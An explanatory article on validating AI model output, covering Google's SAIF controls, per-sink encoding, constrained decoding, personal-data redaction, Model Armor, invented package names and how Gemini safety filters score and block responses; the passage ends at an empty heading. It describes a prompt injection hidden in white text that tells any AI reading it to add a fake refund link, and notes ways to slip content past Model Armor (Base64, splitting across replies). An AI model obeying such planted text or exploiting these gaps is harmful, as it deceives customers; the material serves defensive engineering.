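# Output validation for AI systems: safety filters, citation filters, grounding and indemnification

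## What is insecure model output, and what does output validation do about it?

Output validation means checking an AI model's response before it reaches a person, a web page, a database or another program. The check may stop the response, empty it or clean it. Companies that build products on AI models need it because they cannot predict everything a model will write, and because software often acts on the text before anyone has read it. Cloud vendors group several different tools under this heading. Safety filters look for harmful content, citation filters look for long copied passages, and grounding ties an answer to sources. Vendors also include indemnification, a contractual promise to cover certain legal claims, although it does not check the output.

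### Models, tokens and prompts

A language model generates text from statistical patterns in its training data. *SAIF risk map components*, part of Google's security guidance for AI, describes a model as a combination of code and weights, which are internal values set during training. The model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. This choice usually involves some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

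Developers can adjust how a model generates text. *Model Output Filtering and Sanitisation*, a security control from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, lists settings that narrow the choice of next token, cap the length of a response or stop it at a chosen sequence. None of these settings addresses the effects the text could have once it leaves the model. Because the model produces tokens one at a time, an application can show the start of an answer before the rest exists, in which case a filter has to judge unfinished text.

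The prompt is everything the model receives: the user's question, the developer's standing instructions (usually called system instructions), the earlier conversation and any documents the application has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which prompt injection exploits. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, traces the attack to the blurry boundary between instructions and input data. An attacker can type the unwanted instruction directly, or plant it in a document, email or website that the model will read later. Google counts jailbreaks, which get a model to do things it was trained to avoid, as one type of prompt injection.

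A retailer's support assistant might answer customers' questions from company documents and web pages, display its answers as formatted text in the browser, and look up orders in a database. One of those web pages could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI that reads it to end its answer with a link to a fake refund site. The customer would never see the instruction, but the model would receive it in the same prompt as the customer's question and might well follow it.

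### A failure of handling

Insecure Model Output is one of fifteen risks in the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which Google introduced in 2023 as a public version of its internal framework. Google defines the risk as output that reaches a user or another system without appropriate validation, rewriting or formatting. SAIF pairs each risk with controls.

So the fault lies in how the output is handled, because the same text can be safe in one place and harmful in another. A command that deletes a table of orders is harmless when displayed in a programming tutorial, but it erases the orders if the support assistant's database runs it. This is why Google lists only "Model Consumers", its term for those who build products on a model, as able to mitigate the risk. The "Model Creators" who train the model don't know where its text will be used.

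Model output can be insecure even when nobody is attacking. In one of Google's examples, a business owner asks a model for a promotional email, and the text unexpectedly includes a link that delivers malware. In Google's other example, someone deliberately asks for a phishing email that uses details about a particular target.

Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, a guided tour of the same fifteen risks, calls insecure output inherent to AI models because they are non-deterministic. That seems to be only part of the reason, since a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would still reproduce the fake refund link if the planted line were in its prompt. The larger difficulty is that the retailer cannot list all the pages and questions the assistant will process, so it cannot test every response beforehand.

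### Block, nullify, sanitise

Google's *Controls* describes SAIF's control for insecure model output as blocking, nullifying or sanitising that output before passing it to applications, extensions or users. Google does not define these three terms separately, so the differences between them have to come from ordinary software practice.

Blocking means refusing to pass the response on. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to erase all trace of a purchase, and the model writes a database command that would delete the whole orders table. The application detects that the command is not a lookup, so it doesn't send it to the database and shows the customer a fixed message instead.

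Nullifying means replacing a bad value with an empty one so that the rest of the program can continue. For example, if the model supplies someone else's order number for a lookup, the application empties the field, the lookup finds nothing, and the assistant replies that it cannot find the order. This is safe only if the receiving system handles empty values sensibly. A carelessly written lookup might return every order in the table when it receives no order number.

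Sanitising means removing or neutralising the dangerous part of an output and keeping the rest. The assistant's answer about returns may be correct and useful apart from its last line, the link to the fake refund site. The application can remove the link and show the rest. It could also encode suspect formatting so that the browser displays the characters instead of acting on them. Sanitising preserves the most value for the customer, but the application has to be able to detect the dangerous part, and a list of known malicious addresses will miss one registered this morning.

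FINOS has a slightly different list of responses to output that violates policy: redact, encode or reject. Rejecting is the same as blocking, and redacting and encoding are both ways of sanitising. The FINOS list has no equivalent of nullifying.

The term "output validation" is older than language models. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists it, along with "output sanitization", as an alternative term in its entry on output that a program has failed to encode or escape properly. Special characters in such output lead the receiving component to treat data as a command. Prompt injection is much the same problem at the model's input. The support assistant is exposed to this confusion both when the model reads a web page and when a browser or database processes the model's output.

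### The five risks

Google's own pages are inconsistent about which risks output validation addresses. The controls page lists four and omits Insecure Model Output, which it places under adversarial training and testing. On the risks page, however, output validation is the only control listed for Insecure Model Output. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) lists all five risks. It makes sense to include the fifth, since Insecure Model Output is by definition a failure to check the model's output.

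Output validation can limit the damage from prompt injection by catching the fake refund link before it reaches the customer. It can't prevent the injection itself, because the model has already followed the planted instruction by the time there is a response to check. Google also assigns input validation and adversarial training to this risk.

Rogue actions are unintended actions that a model-based agent carries out through its connections to other software, by accident or under attack. Deleting the orders table would be one. The support assistant is only supposed to look things up, so the retailer can add a second defence by giving it a read-only database account. Google lists limited permissions and user approval alongside output validation as defences against rogue actions.

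Sensitive data disclosure occurs when the model reveals private or confidential material, such as memorised training data, another user's chat history, or the retailer's confidential standing instructions. Inferred sensitive data, by contrast, is not in the training data. For example, the assistant might guess from a purchase history that a customer is pregnant, and mention it. Google treats a correct inference as a possible privacy incident, even if the model produced it as part of a hallucination (a fluent invention), and a false one as a question of factuality. A filter that checks only the text cannot determine whether the inference is correct.

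Insecure model output, the fifth, covers what is left, such as the accidental malware link in the promotional email.

### Dangerous output and false output

A response can be safe to process and still be wrong, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, treats these as separate problems. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the vulnerability as insufficient checking of a model's output before it passes to other components. For example, a browser might run a script that the model wrote, or a server might execute the model's text as a system command. Overreliance is the broader concern that people depend too much on the output being accurate and appropriate.

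Suppose the support assistant tells a customer that the returns period is 90 days, when the policy allows 30. The sentence contains no script, link or personal data, so it would pass every check described so far. Other responses are accurate but unsafe, such as a correct delivery date with a malicious script attached.

False output can still be costly, and escaping it for the browser does not correct it. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, describes a Canadian airline whose chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy. The airline refused to honour the chatbot's promise, the customer sued, and the airline had to pay $812.02.

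The security catalogues mostly follow OWASP in separating insecure output from misinformation. CoSAI (2025) matched SAIF's Insecure Model Output to OWASP's improper output handling, but found no exact counterpart for OWASP's misinformation entry among SAIF's fifteen risks. FINOS is less strict about the separation, and its threat list puts "insecure" and "unreliable" output, including hallucinations, under one entry. But it requires validating output only for format, malicious patterns, sensitive data and inappropriate content, not for truth.

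A factual error can become a security problem when somebody acts on it. OWASP notes that a model writing code may name a software package that does not exist, and that developers may download malware as a result. The distinction between the two is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. An application can make text safe for a browser without knowing whether it is true, but it has to consult the returns policy to check a returns period.

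### What the provider supplies and what the customer adds

Curry and Beanish divide each SAIF control into what Google does by default and what the customer "should consider". Their guide is for businesses that use Gemini models through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI development. It does not cover the consumer Gemini apps.

For output validation, Google provides safety filters, citation filters and indemnification. Safety filters that customers cannot configure are always on, and block the most harmful kinds of content and certain kinds of sensitive personal information. Citation filters limit lengthy reproduction of existing material, and when a Gemini feature quotes extensively from a web page, it cites the page. Indemnification covers, under defined conditions, allegations that the training data or the generated output infringes someone's intellectual property.

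The customer can add four more safeguards. Configurable safety filters block hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content at thresholds the customer sets. System instructions specify how the model should behave. Model Armor, a separate service that also works with other companies' models, checks responses for harmful content, sensitive data and malicious links. Grounding connects answers to Google Search, Google Maps or the customer's own data.

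Only four of these seven items inspect a response: the two kinds of safety filter, the citation filter and Model Armor. System instructions and grounding act earlier, by changing what the model is likely to write. Curry and Beanish suggest that system instructions can "augment or replace" safety filters, but "replace" seems too strong. An instruction is part of the prompt, so injected text may override it. A separate filter can still catch the response if that happens.

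Indemnification applies later than the other measures. If the assistant's product description copies a rival's catalogue, the indemnity does not block or change the text, but it may compensate for the loss once the rival has made a claim. It covers only intellectual property claims, so it does not cover the harm to a customer who follows the fake refund link or a retailer left with an empty orders table.

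None of the seven items on the list encodes text for a browser or checks that a database command only looks up data, and failures to do these things are what concern OWASP most. Whoever writes the retailer's application has to do both. Google Cloud does recommend one of the optional items, a dedicated AI firewall such as Model Armor, to inspect every output for leaks of sensitive data before it reaches the user.

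### SAIF under the Coalition for Secure AI

Google no longer develops SAIF's risk catalogue alone. Adkins and Venables (2024), in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, announced an industry forum that would build on the framework. Its founding sponsors included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025), from OASIS Open, the standards consortium that hosts CoSAI, reports that Google donated the SAIF data to the coalition in September 2025.

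The data became the CoSAI Risk Map, which CoSAI keeps in a public code repository. The following month, CoSAI split the map's single box for agents and plugins into separate components, including tools, memory and the handling of an agent's inputs and outputs. OWASP has since joined CoSAI's technical steering committee, according to the coalition's second-year review (CoSAI, 2026).

CoSAI has also replaced the split between Model Creators and Model Consumers with eight roles, in a framework it approved in May 2026. In the framework's example, which closely resembles the retailer's case, a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting it, and the cloud platform for isolating its customers from one another. The application developer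 is responsible for the guardrails and for the access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation deploying the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and responding to the incident.

CoSAI's principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party does not fit output checks well. The framework assigns output filtering to application developers, but it also makes the model provider accountable for "content filtering and moderation" and expects whoever runs the model to validate outputs. A retailer would still have to agree with its suppliers on who runs which check. The framework sets no penalty for a party that fails to do its part, and leaves liability to regulation, contracts and governance policy.

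## How can an application safely display, store or run model output?

An application has to prepare model output separately for each sink, meaning each place where the text takes effect, because different characters have special meaning in browsers, databases and command lines. Text that is harmless in one sink can act as an instruction in another.

Suppose the retailer's support assistant writes a short title for every conversation, and one of them reads:

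`O'Brien's <b>urgent</b> refund; order 48213`

The title is not an attack, and any member of staff would understand it. But it causes errors if the application, without preparing it first, displays it on a web page, copies it into an email, stores it in a database, passes it to a program that makes PDFs or uses it as a file name.

### One title in five sinks

On a web page, angle brackets enclose formatting instructions, so if a title contains `<b>urgent</b>`, the browser hides the tags and shows "urgent" in bold. The browser would also run a script in the title, and that script could act with the permissions of whoever had the page open, a failure known as cross-site scripting. The main defence is encoding, in which the application replaces every `<` with `&lt;` just before display. Browsers show `&lt;` as an angle bracket but do not treat it as the start of a tag.

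OWASP advises matching the encoding to the context, and a single page contains several contexts. For instance, quotation marks matter inside a tag. A link that begins with `javascript:` can run code without containing any character that HTML encoding replaces, so the application also has to check how each link starts. OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, a set of rules sent with the page that can limit the browser to running scripts the developer has approved. The browser then won't run a script that the encoding missed, but it will still show any misleading text around it.

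HTML emails need the same encoding. If the retailer's email template inserts the title unencoded, an attacker's link or form can arrive under the retailer's name, which is why OWASP associates this sink with phishing. A line break in the subject line can start a new header, such as one that adds a recipient, so the application should remove line breaks there.

In SQL, the usual language for database commands, apostrophes mark the beginning and end of a piece of text. If the application pastes the title into a command, the database treats the text as ending after the "O" and rejects the rest as invalid. In an SQL injection attack, the attacker writes the rest so that it forms a valid command. A parameterised query prevents this. The application sends the command with an empty slot for the title, and sends the title separately. The database fixes the command's structure before filling the slot,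 so the title can't change it.

The database should store the original title, and the application should encode it when outputting it. A title encoded for the web before storage would appear in a plain-text email as `&lt;b&gt;urgent&lt;/b&gt;`.

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) attributes 24 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in real software to the use of model output without proper validation. Five of them were SQL injection. According to *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), the main difference from older web attacks is that the model itself produces the dangerous text. The paper recommends HTML escaping and parameterised queries, which web developers already use.

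On a Unix command line, a semicolon ends one command and begins the next. If the application pastes the title after the name of its PDF program, the computer will try to run a second program called `order`. Developers can escape the special characters, but the rules differ between systems and are easy to get wrong. It is safer to start the PDF program directly, without a command line, and pass it the title as a single argument. Even then, the program may treat a title that starts with a hyphen as an option.

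The title fails as a file name because `</b>` contains a slash. The operating system treats everything before the slash as a folder, finds no such folder and refuses to save the file. A title that began with `../` would be worse, because those characters mean "the folder above" and could make the application overwrite a file elsewhere, a problem called path traversal. The application can prevent this by working out the full path and confirming that it lies inside the intended folder. It is simpler to name the file after the application's own record number instead of the title.

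### Links and remote images

The retailer can't encode everything, because it wants the assistant's answers to contain headings and working links. Many assistants write in Markdown, a formatting notation that the application converts into HTML. A link does nothing until the customer clicks on it, but a browser normally contacts an outside server to fetch a remote image as soon as it displays the page.

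An allow-list restricts links and images to addresses the retailer has chosen, such as its own site and its courier's tracking page. It would stop the fake refund link even if the attacker had registered the site that morning. But an attacker could still get around the list by using a listed site that forwards visitors to any address or hosts files from strangers.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google's Gemini sanitises Markdown to stop external images from being displayed, and uses Google's Safe Browsing service to remove potentially malicious links. The image rule is meant to prevent flaws like EchoLeak, a publicly disclosed data leak through displayed output. It covers every external image, whereas the link check works only if Google has recognised the address as dangerous. A general assistant probably has to accept that weakness because its users want links to the whole web, but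 a shop's support assistant does not have to.

### Are these guarantees firmer than a classifier's?

Encoding and parameterised queries are more reliable than safety classifiers against the failures they address. A classifier estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, so an attacker can keep rewording an attack until one version gets through. Encoding replaces every angle bracket, so it doesn't depend on detecting attacks. When done correctly, it rules out a whole class of failure at the point where it is applied, and a parameterised query does the same for the values in a database command. The guarantee holds only if developers apply the right method everywhere, because a single missed page can leave the application open to attack.

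Nor do these methods judge meaning. A perfectly encoded answer can still tell the customer to ring a fraudster's phone number.

A permitted query can also do harm. If the model supplies a stranger's order number, a parameterised query runs as intended and returns the stranger's address. To prevent this, the application has to add its own condition that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and take that customer's identity from the login rather than from the model.

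Parameters help less when the model writes the whole query, as with the command to delete the orders table, because the model then controls the query's structure as well as its values. A read-only account would prevent the deletion but would still allow a query that lists every customer's address. The retailer could instead write a fixed set of queries and let the model choose among them. Customers would lose some flexibility, but the model could no longer write a harmful query.

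Some applications run whole programs that a model has written, for example to draw a chart of a customer's spending. The usual defence is a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time, memory, files and network access. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach but doesn't check whether the program is harmful. If the developer gives the sandbox a live connection to a database of orders, the sandbox doesn't protect those orders. Whatever the program prints is still untrusted text, so the application has to encode it before displaying it.

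### Schemas and constrained decoding

Applications that act on model output usually ask for it in a fixed structure. The most common is JSON, a text format made up of named fields. A schema lists the fields and the type of value that each can hold. For a returns request, the retailer might want a whole number for the order, true or false for eligibility, and a whole number for the length of the returns period in days. The model might reply:

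```json
{"order": 48213, "eligible": true, "returns_days": 90}
```

Once the response is complete, the application validates it against a schema. It reads the text as JSON and checks that every required field is there with the right type of value. If either step fails, it rejects the response or asks the model to try again. This response passes, even though the retailer's policy allows only 30 days.

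Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is generating. Software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid string. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next, blocks all the others, picks one of the allowed tokens, adds it to the output and updates its position in the grammar. The loop repeats until the object is complete. The software blocks a token by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

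After `"returns_days":` the grammar requires a number. Suppose the correct answer is 30, and without constraints the model would give "90" a probability of 50%, "thirty" 30% and "30" 20%. The software blocks "thirty" because it is a word, and rescales the other two to add up to 100%. "90" now has a probability of 0.5/0.7, or 71%, and "30" has 29%. The output is certain to be a number, but the chance of a correct answer has fallen from 50% ("thirty" or "30") to 29%.

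It isn't clear how often this matters in practice. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple versions of constrained decoding made the content worse, but Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to 4% on their own tasks. The effect probably depends on the task and on how well the format suits the answers the model would otherwise give.

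The guarantee also depends on converting the schema correctly. Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 real schemas and compared six constrained-decoding systems. The best system supported twice as many schemas as the worst. Guidance, the open-source top performer, belongs to the project that hosts the benchmark, so its lead deserves some caution. The closed systems from OpenAI and Google generally supported the fewest schemas, but their output was very reliable for the ones they accepted. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that grammars built from a specific schema worked better than a general JSON grammar, but its conversion script produced no valid grammar for some schemas. Validating the finished response against the schema as well takes little compute and catches errors in the conversion.

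Neither method checks whether the values are right. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the response with a reference answer. Nearly all responses fitted the schema, but the best scores for exactly correct values were 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text extracted from document images and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict and counted "United States" as wrong where the reference said "American", so the error rates overstate how many answers would mislead anyone.

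The software around the model can also cause output to break the required format. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) ran business tasks 5,400 times through six Python set-ups that shared the same model. Three set-ups almost always produced valid output and scored 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1 for quality. The other three did much worse, which pulled overall validity down to 68%. Automated scoring also flagged many valid responses as wrong, especially on data extraction and compliance questions, but people have not yet confirmed those flags.

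A tighter schema helps when the right answers form a short list. The retailer would do better to read the returns period from its own records, because a schema that allowed only 30 in the last field would make the model's answer redundant.

### Redacting personal data

Redaction finds personal data and masks or replaces it, including data that a schema can't keep out, such as a card number in a free-text answer. Developers use two main redaction methods, often together.

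Pattern matching works for data with a fixed format, such as payment card numbers. The application finds a run of digits of the right length, then checks the last digit, which card issuers calculate from the others. About one in ten random numbers passes this check, so the application will sometimes black out a parcel tracking number. It will also miss a card number that the model has written out in words.

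Names and addresses don't follow a fixed format, so developers detect them with trained recognisers. These models learn from labelled examples to use the surrounding words to classify "Georgia" as a customer, a place or an armchair in the catalogue. Their errors are harder to predict than those of pattern matching. A recogniser may miss a name that was rare in its training examples, or mistake the armchair for a customer and delete its name from the answer. Even removing every name doesn't guarantee anonymity, because "the head teacher who ordered a wheelchair ramp" may identify someone in a small town.

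### What Model Armor scans

Model Armor, the optional screening service in Google Cloud, includes a tool for personal data alongside several other filters. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists what it can look for in a response:

- hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content
- child sexual abuse material, a check that customers cannot turn off
- signs of prompt injection and jailbreaks
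- sensitive data
- malicious links, among the first 256 web addresses in the response

The basic setting for sensitive data detects card and financial account numbers, two kinds of US identity number, and Google Cloud passwords and keys. It does not detect names or postal addresses. To redact data, the customer has to set up the advanced version. Both versions are separate from the personal data filters that Google builds into its models' service.

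Customers can set Model Armor to only log violations or to also return a verdict to block. Google Cloud advises starting with logging to see how much the filters would block. The application has to do the blocking itself. According to Google Cloud's *Protect AI applications with Model Armor*, Model Armor returns its findings and the application's own logic "then decides what to do next". A developer who forgets to act on the verdict therefore has no protection. Blocking can also remove more than necessary. In Google Cloud's example of a web summary that contains a phishing link, the user loses the whole summary, although an allow-list could have removed only the link.

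Model Armor examines each response without the earlier conversation, so it may miss a card number that the assistant splits across two replies. It also doesn't decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters and digits, so text that would fail the check in plain form can pass when encoded.

### Invented software packages

Code written by a model can lead developers to install malware on their computers. Most programs depend on packages, ready-made code that developers download by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes invent package names, and since anyone can upload to these registries, an attacker can publish malware under an invented name.

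Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models name packages that do not exist. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, using programming questions drawn from the website Stack Overflow and from descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from installation commands and by asking each model what its code required, then checked the names against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

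The invented names often recurred, which makes them more useful to attackers. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%.

Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a package exists before installing it is not enough, because an attacker may already have registered a malicious package under the invented name. To account for this, *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as invented if someone first registered it after the model's training data ended, because the model could not have learned about it. A developer could treat such a recent registration date as a warning sign, though many new packages are genuine.

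*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Across 199,840 responses, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open-weight model, from DeepSeek, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the commercial models. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a single malicious package under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

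Attackers don't seem to be exploiting this on a large scale so far. About 1% of the invented names appeared in a registry within six months, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of those. At least one contained malware, though, and the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

The rates depend on how researchers count. Churilov's first estimates fell by about a fifth after he checked names against the live registries and stopped counting cases where the code was correct but used a real package's internal name. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier methods had wrongly counted a programming language's own standard modules as invented packages, which raised the rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

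Djire and colleagues also tested seven defences on eight small open models. Giving the model information from the registry reduced invented package names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. When the prompts themselves contained made-up names, the rate rose by up to 45 percentage points. Larger models also make this mistake. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models responded to one request as if a non-existent package were real. Even the model with the lowest error rate gave installation instructions for an imaginary package that would sanitise HTML, and attributed it to Microsoft. A developer who followed those instructions to protect an application could have installed malicious code.

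Constrained decoding can give a firmer guarantee against invented package names by using a list of real packages as the grammar. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) detects installation commands and then blocks every token that could not lead to a name on the list. This reduced the rate of invented names to zero on all five models tested and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response. A package that an attacker has already registered can still get through if it is on the list. A company can prevent this by using a shorter list of packages it has reviewed, which it can enforce at installation even if its model provider doesn't support constrained decoding.

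### Vulnerabilities in generated code

Code that uses only genuine packages can still contain security flaws, including the missing encoding and path checks that make output handling unsafe. If the retailer's developers ask a model to write the page that displays conversation titles, the model may leave out the encoding.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven companies on 119 short programming tasks in five languages. Each task involved a security risk that the prompt did not mention. The researchers ran each of the 380,800 generated programs against ordinary tests and an input designed to trigger the flaw. Newer models wrote more code that was both working and secure. But even among the newest flagship models in the study, between 13% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) of programs worked but were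 insecure, so ordinary testing would have passed them.

Results are worse on larger tasks. In BaxBench, a benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues summarise, models write complete server applications, and attacks succeeded against about half of the applications that worked. *RealSec-bench* (2026) sets tasks inside real software projects, and no model tested produced code that was both correct and secure more than 6% of the time. The failures include code that didn't work, so this figure doesn't mean that 94% of the programs were vulnerable.

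Many of the flaws that Santos de Moura and colleagues found were failures to neutralise text for the place it would be used. Nearly every model wrote code that copied outside text into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. Programs in C omitted the escaping needed for web pages most often. Python and Go provide an escaping function, but a model working in C has to write its own.

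The choice of library also made a large difference. Among working programs that loaded data in YAML format, 80% of those in Python were insecure, compared with none in JavaScript. The Python prompts imported a loader that can run code hidden in the data, and most models used it, while the JavaScript library is safe by default. Developers can therefore give the model libraries whose ordinary calls are safe. They should also repeat their security tests whenever they change models, because some newer versions reintroduced flaws that earlier ones had mostly avoided.

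## How does a safety filter decide to block a response?

A safety filter is a classifier, separate from the model that wrote the response, that scores the text for several kinds of harm and blocks it if a score reaches a threshold. The scores are estimates. A fixed rule works for encoding angle brackets, which always look the same, but no fixed rule can separate harmful text from harmless text. "I'll kill you", for example, might be a threat, a joke between friends or a line from a novel.

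### How a classifier learns to score text

Developers start with a large collection of texts that people have labelled, for example as harassment or not harassment. The classifier processes a text and produces a raw number for each category. In a common design, a formula then converts each raw number *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw number of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a raw number of 3 gives 0.95. During training, software calculates a penalty for the difference between each score and its label. If people labelled the text as harassment, the penalty is −ln(score), which is 0.05 for a score of 0.95 and 3.0 for a score of 0.05. The software adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the penalty and repeats this with more examples. The classifier ends up giving high scores to texts that resemble the ones people labelled as harmful, without applying a written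 definition of harassment.

The choice of training examples therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a mixture of real-world data with identifying details removed, labels from experts, and synthetic examples. OpenAI also uses active learning to choose which texts are most worth labelling next. If a word for an ethnic group appears mostly in hateful training texts, the classifier may treat the word itself as a sign of hate. To counter this bias, OpenAI created synthetic examples by filling sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. Adding 69,000 of these examples to an earlier version raised its average accuracy measure for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

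OpenAI's classifier returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, plus an overall flag. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because a text can be both violent and sexual. Three categories concern self-harm: general content, a person's stated intention, and instructions. This lets an application treat a customer in distress differently from a response that explains a method.

OpenAI also calibrates the scores to reflect how likely the text is to match the category, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. If a classifier were perfectly calibrated, 80% of the texts that score 0.8 would belong to the category. But a retailer can't assume the same percentage for its own conversations, because they may differ greatly from the texts OpenAI used.

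### Gemini's fixed and adjustable filters

Ahmed and Iyer (2025) explain in *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions* that Google's filters for Gemini run independently of the model. One non-configurable filter blocks child sexual abuse material, and another blocks sensitive personal information such as financial account numbers and national identity numbers. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes always-active, built-in protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

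The configurable filters cover four categories, which Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* defines as follows:

- hate speech: negative or harmful comments about people's identity or protected attributes
- harassment: threatening, bullying or abusive comments aimed at another individual
- sexually explicit content: references to sexual acts, or other lewd material
- dangerous content: text that promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities

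None of these would catch the retailer's wrong returns period, and a polite sentence containing the fake refund link would probably score close to zero in all four. Google also offers a jailbreak classifier, which checks prompts and is off by default.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether the four main filters check prompts as well as responses. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* says they check only responses, while Google's instructions for app developers say they check both. A retailer that needs its customers' messages screened should test the filters on prompts or use a separate service.

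### Probability and severity

Each category gets two scores between 0 and 1. The probability score is the filter's confidence that the text belongs to the category, and the severity score estimates how bad the harm would be. Friendly insults might score high for probability and low for severity, while a historical account of a battle might do the opposite. Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, but many people would consider the second more severe.

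The filter converts each score into one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high. Google Cloud does not give the boundaries between levels, and they seem to vary across its examples. A severity of 0.28 is low for hate speech, but 0.22 is medium for harassment, and 0.77 is only medium for a jailbreak attempt. The boundaries may differ by category, or Google may have changed them between versions. An application that makes its own decisions should therefore use the levels rather than set a cut-off for the raw scores.

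Customers then choose a threshold for each category and one of two blocking methods. The default method on Google Cloud is called `SEVERITY`, but it uses both the probability and severity scores and blocks a response if either one reaches the threshold. The `PROBABILITY` method ignores severity.

Google Cloud gives two examples of blocked responses. One response scored 0.95 for probability and 0.43 for severity in the dangerous content category. Another scored 0.72 and 0.31 for harassment. Each threshold would have the following effect:

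| Threshold | Dangerous content: probability high, severity medium | Harassment: probability medium, severity medium |
|---|---|---|
| `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE` | Blocks | Blocks |
| `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` | Blocks | Blocks |
| `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` | Blocks, because probability is high | Lets through |
| `BLOCK_NONE` | Lets through and returns the scores | Lets through and returns the scores |
| `OFF` | Lets through without scores | Lets through without scores |

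The two methods agree on every row of this table, but they can differ. The response with the dangerous content also received a hate speech rating, with negligible probability (0.11) and low severity (0.28). At the strictest threshold for hate speech, `SEVERITY` would block the response on this rating alone, but `PROBABILITY` would not.

Google Cloud's web console uses only probability, so its "Block few" setting blocks only responses with a high probability of harm. The matching setting in the programming interface, `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`, also blocks high-severity responses unless the developer changes the method. The retailer's assistant might therefore block more responses in live use than it did when the developer tested it in the console.

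The harassment example also shows how much the result depends on what the model happens to write. Google asked the model to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. Google Cloud publishes sample results in several programming languages, all with the strictest threshold. Harassment scored 0.72 for probability in the Python sample and 0.46 in the Java sample, and the filter blocked both responses. In the Go sample it scored 0.0003, and the response passed. The filter scored the finished text each time, and the model had presumably written different insults. Blocking is also debatable here, since Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual and these insults were aimed at the universe.

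### Stop codes and the empty response

When Gemini stops generating, the response includes a code that gives the reason. `STOP` means the answer reached its natural end or a stopping sequence that the developer set, and `MAX_TOKENS` means it reached the length limit. Four codes indicate a filter:

- `SAFETY`: a configurable filter blocked the response
- `SPII`: the response contained sensitive personal information
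- `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`: the response contained prohibited material, usually child sexual abuse material
- `RECITATION`: the citation filter detected possible copying

`OTHER` covers the remaining reasons, such as an unsupported language. If Google rejects the prompt itself, the application receives a separate block reason and no response.

A blocked response is nullified, meaning that its content field comes back empty. In Python, its text is `None`. An application that doesn't check for this might show the customer the word "None" or overwrite a good product description with an empty one. The retailer's application should check the stop code before using the text, and show a fixed message if a filter intervened.

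The filter sends no feedback to the model. If the customer asks again, the prompt doesn't indicate that the last answer was unacceptable, so the model may well write something similar.

In Google's Interactions API, another way of calling Gemini, a block instead makes the whole request fail with an error. The error code `safety` can refer to either the customer's input or the model's response. An application that checks only for an empty content field would need new code to handle the error.

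### What "default" means at Google

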